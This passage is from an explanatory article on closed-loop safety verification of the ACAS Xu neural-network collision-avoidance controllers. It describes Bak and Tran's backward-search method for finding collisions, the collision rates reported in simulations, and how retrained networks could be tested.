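The ten properties are open-loop, meaning each concerns a single decision. In flight, a network makes a new decision every second. Each turn changes the aircraft's position, and each advisory determines which network runs next. A closed-loop analysis follows this whole process.

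High agreement per decision doesn't guarantee that encounters go the same way, because small differences can add up. If every decision had an independent 0.5% chance of differing from the original network's, about 39% of encounters lasting 100 seconds would contain at least one changed advisory (1 − 0.995^100). Real decisions aren't independent, though, and many changes would be harmless.

Networks that depart from the table can be safer or less safe than it. In Julian and colleagues' first 1.5 million simulations, their large network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per ten thousand encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. In one example encounter, a network advised a turn seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near miss. But their first set of 45 small networks had 1.85 per ten thousand, compared with 1.47 for an updated table.

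Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) note in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that no one had proved that the 45 networks prevent collisions from every starting position. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues proved that the original networks keep the aircraft apart in ten particular encounters, including a head-on approach and several in which one aircraft overtakes the other. However, each proof allowed only a little uncertainty about position, and the networks updated their advice every two seconds instead of every second.

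### The original networks can cause collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the full range of speeds and directions. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

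Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. They divide all possible collision states into small groups, using steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees in the first attempt. This gives 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, they calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states where the networks would have advised the turn that leads to the collision.
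4. They repeat this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. In the second case, the rounded system has a path from a valid start to a collision.
5. They replay that path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft don't collide, they use a finer grid and try again.

The first collisions in the original system usually appeared in less than a minute. In one, a slow ownship turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but can't get out of the way in time. Another is more worrying because the networks turn the ownship back into the intruder's path when it is already moving away.

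A third collision happens after 159 seconds, with a relatively slow intruder flying at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before impact, the advice switches from weak left to strong right as the bearing θ jumps from −π to π, which are different inputs for the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. None of the ten properties requires the networks to give the same advice at −π and π, so proving all ten wouldn't rule out such a switch.

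Bak and Tran also obtained a limited safety proof. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collision. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs, not to the original networks, and they checked for collisions only once a second. At these speeds, two aircraft can enter and leave the 500-foot zone between checks. The proof failed at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original system with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

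These collisions are rare among random encounters. In simulations at equal altitude, an average of 17 out of 1.5 million runs ended in a collision, or about 11 per million. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports a similar rate of 0.0008%, or eight per million. Its table caption gives the unit as collisions per million instead of a percentage, but a count from a million simulations would be a whole number. When the intruder turned constantly instead of flying straight, the rate rose to between 411 and 599 per million.

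These rates don't predict accidents in real traffic, because the simulations gave unusual combinations of speed and direction the same weight as common ones. But the individual collisions Bak and Tran found are firm evidence that the original networks can fail under ideal conditions. A retrained network that agreed with the originals on 99.5% of inputs could easily keep the same faults.

### Has anyone tested a retrained network over whole encounters?

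There seems to be no published closed-loop test of an ACAS Xu network retrained with a property loss. The closest result comes from Julian and Kochenderfer, who changed the table instead. They lowered the penalty for unnecessary alerts in the table's reward function, trained networks on the new table, and found that these networks passed their closed-loop check. Such networks can agree less with the old table and still be safer, so agreement with a table is a poor goal if the table alerts too late.

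Bak and Tran's method would suit retrained networks well. It only needs to run the networks, so it would work even if retraining has made them harder for Marabou to analyse, and its code is public. When the aircraft stay at the same altitude, the system uses only five networks, N(1,1) to N(5,1). Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired φ2 on four of these, and the fifth, N(1,1), has no known violation of the ten properties. If the four repaired networks still exist, one could combine them with N(1,1) and test the set immediately.

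The first step would be to replay Bak and Tran's equal-altitude collisions with the repaired networks. A new backward search would then show whether the repairs had introduced others. To compare overall collision rates, one could repeat their 150 million equal-altitude simulations, in which the original networks had about 1,700 collisions. That count varies randomly by around 40, so a 10% change in the collision rate would be easy to detect.
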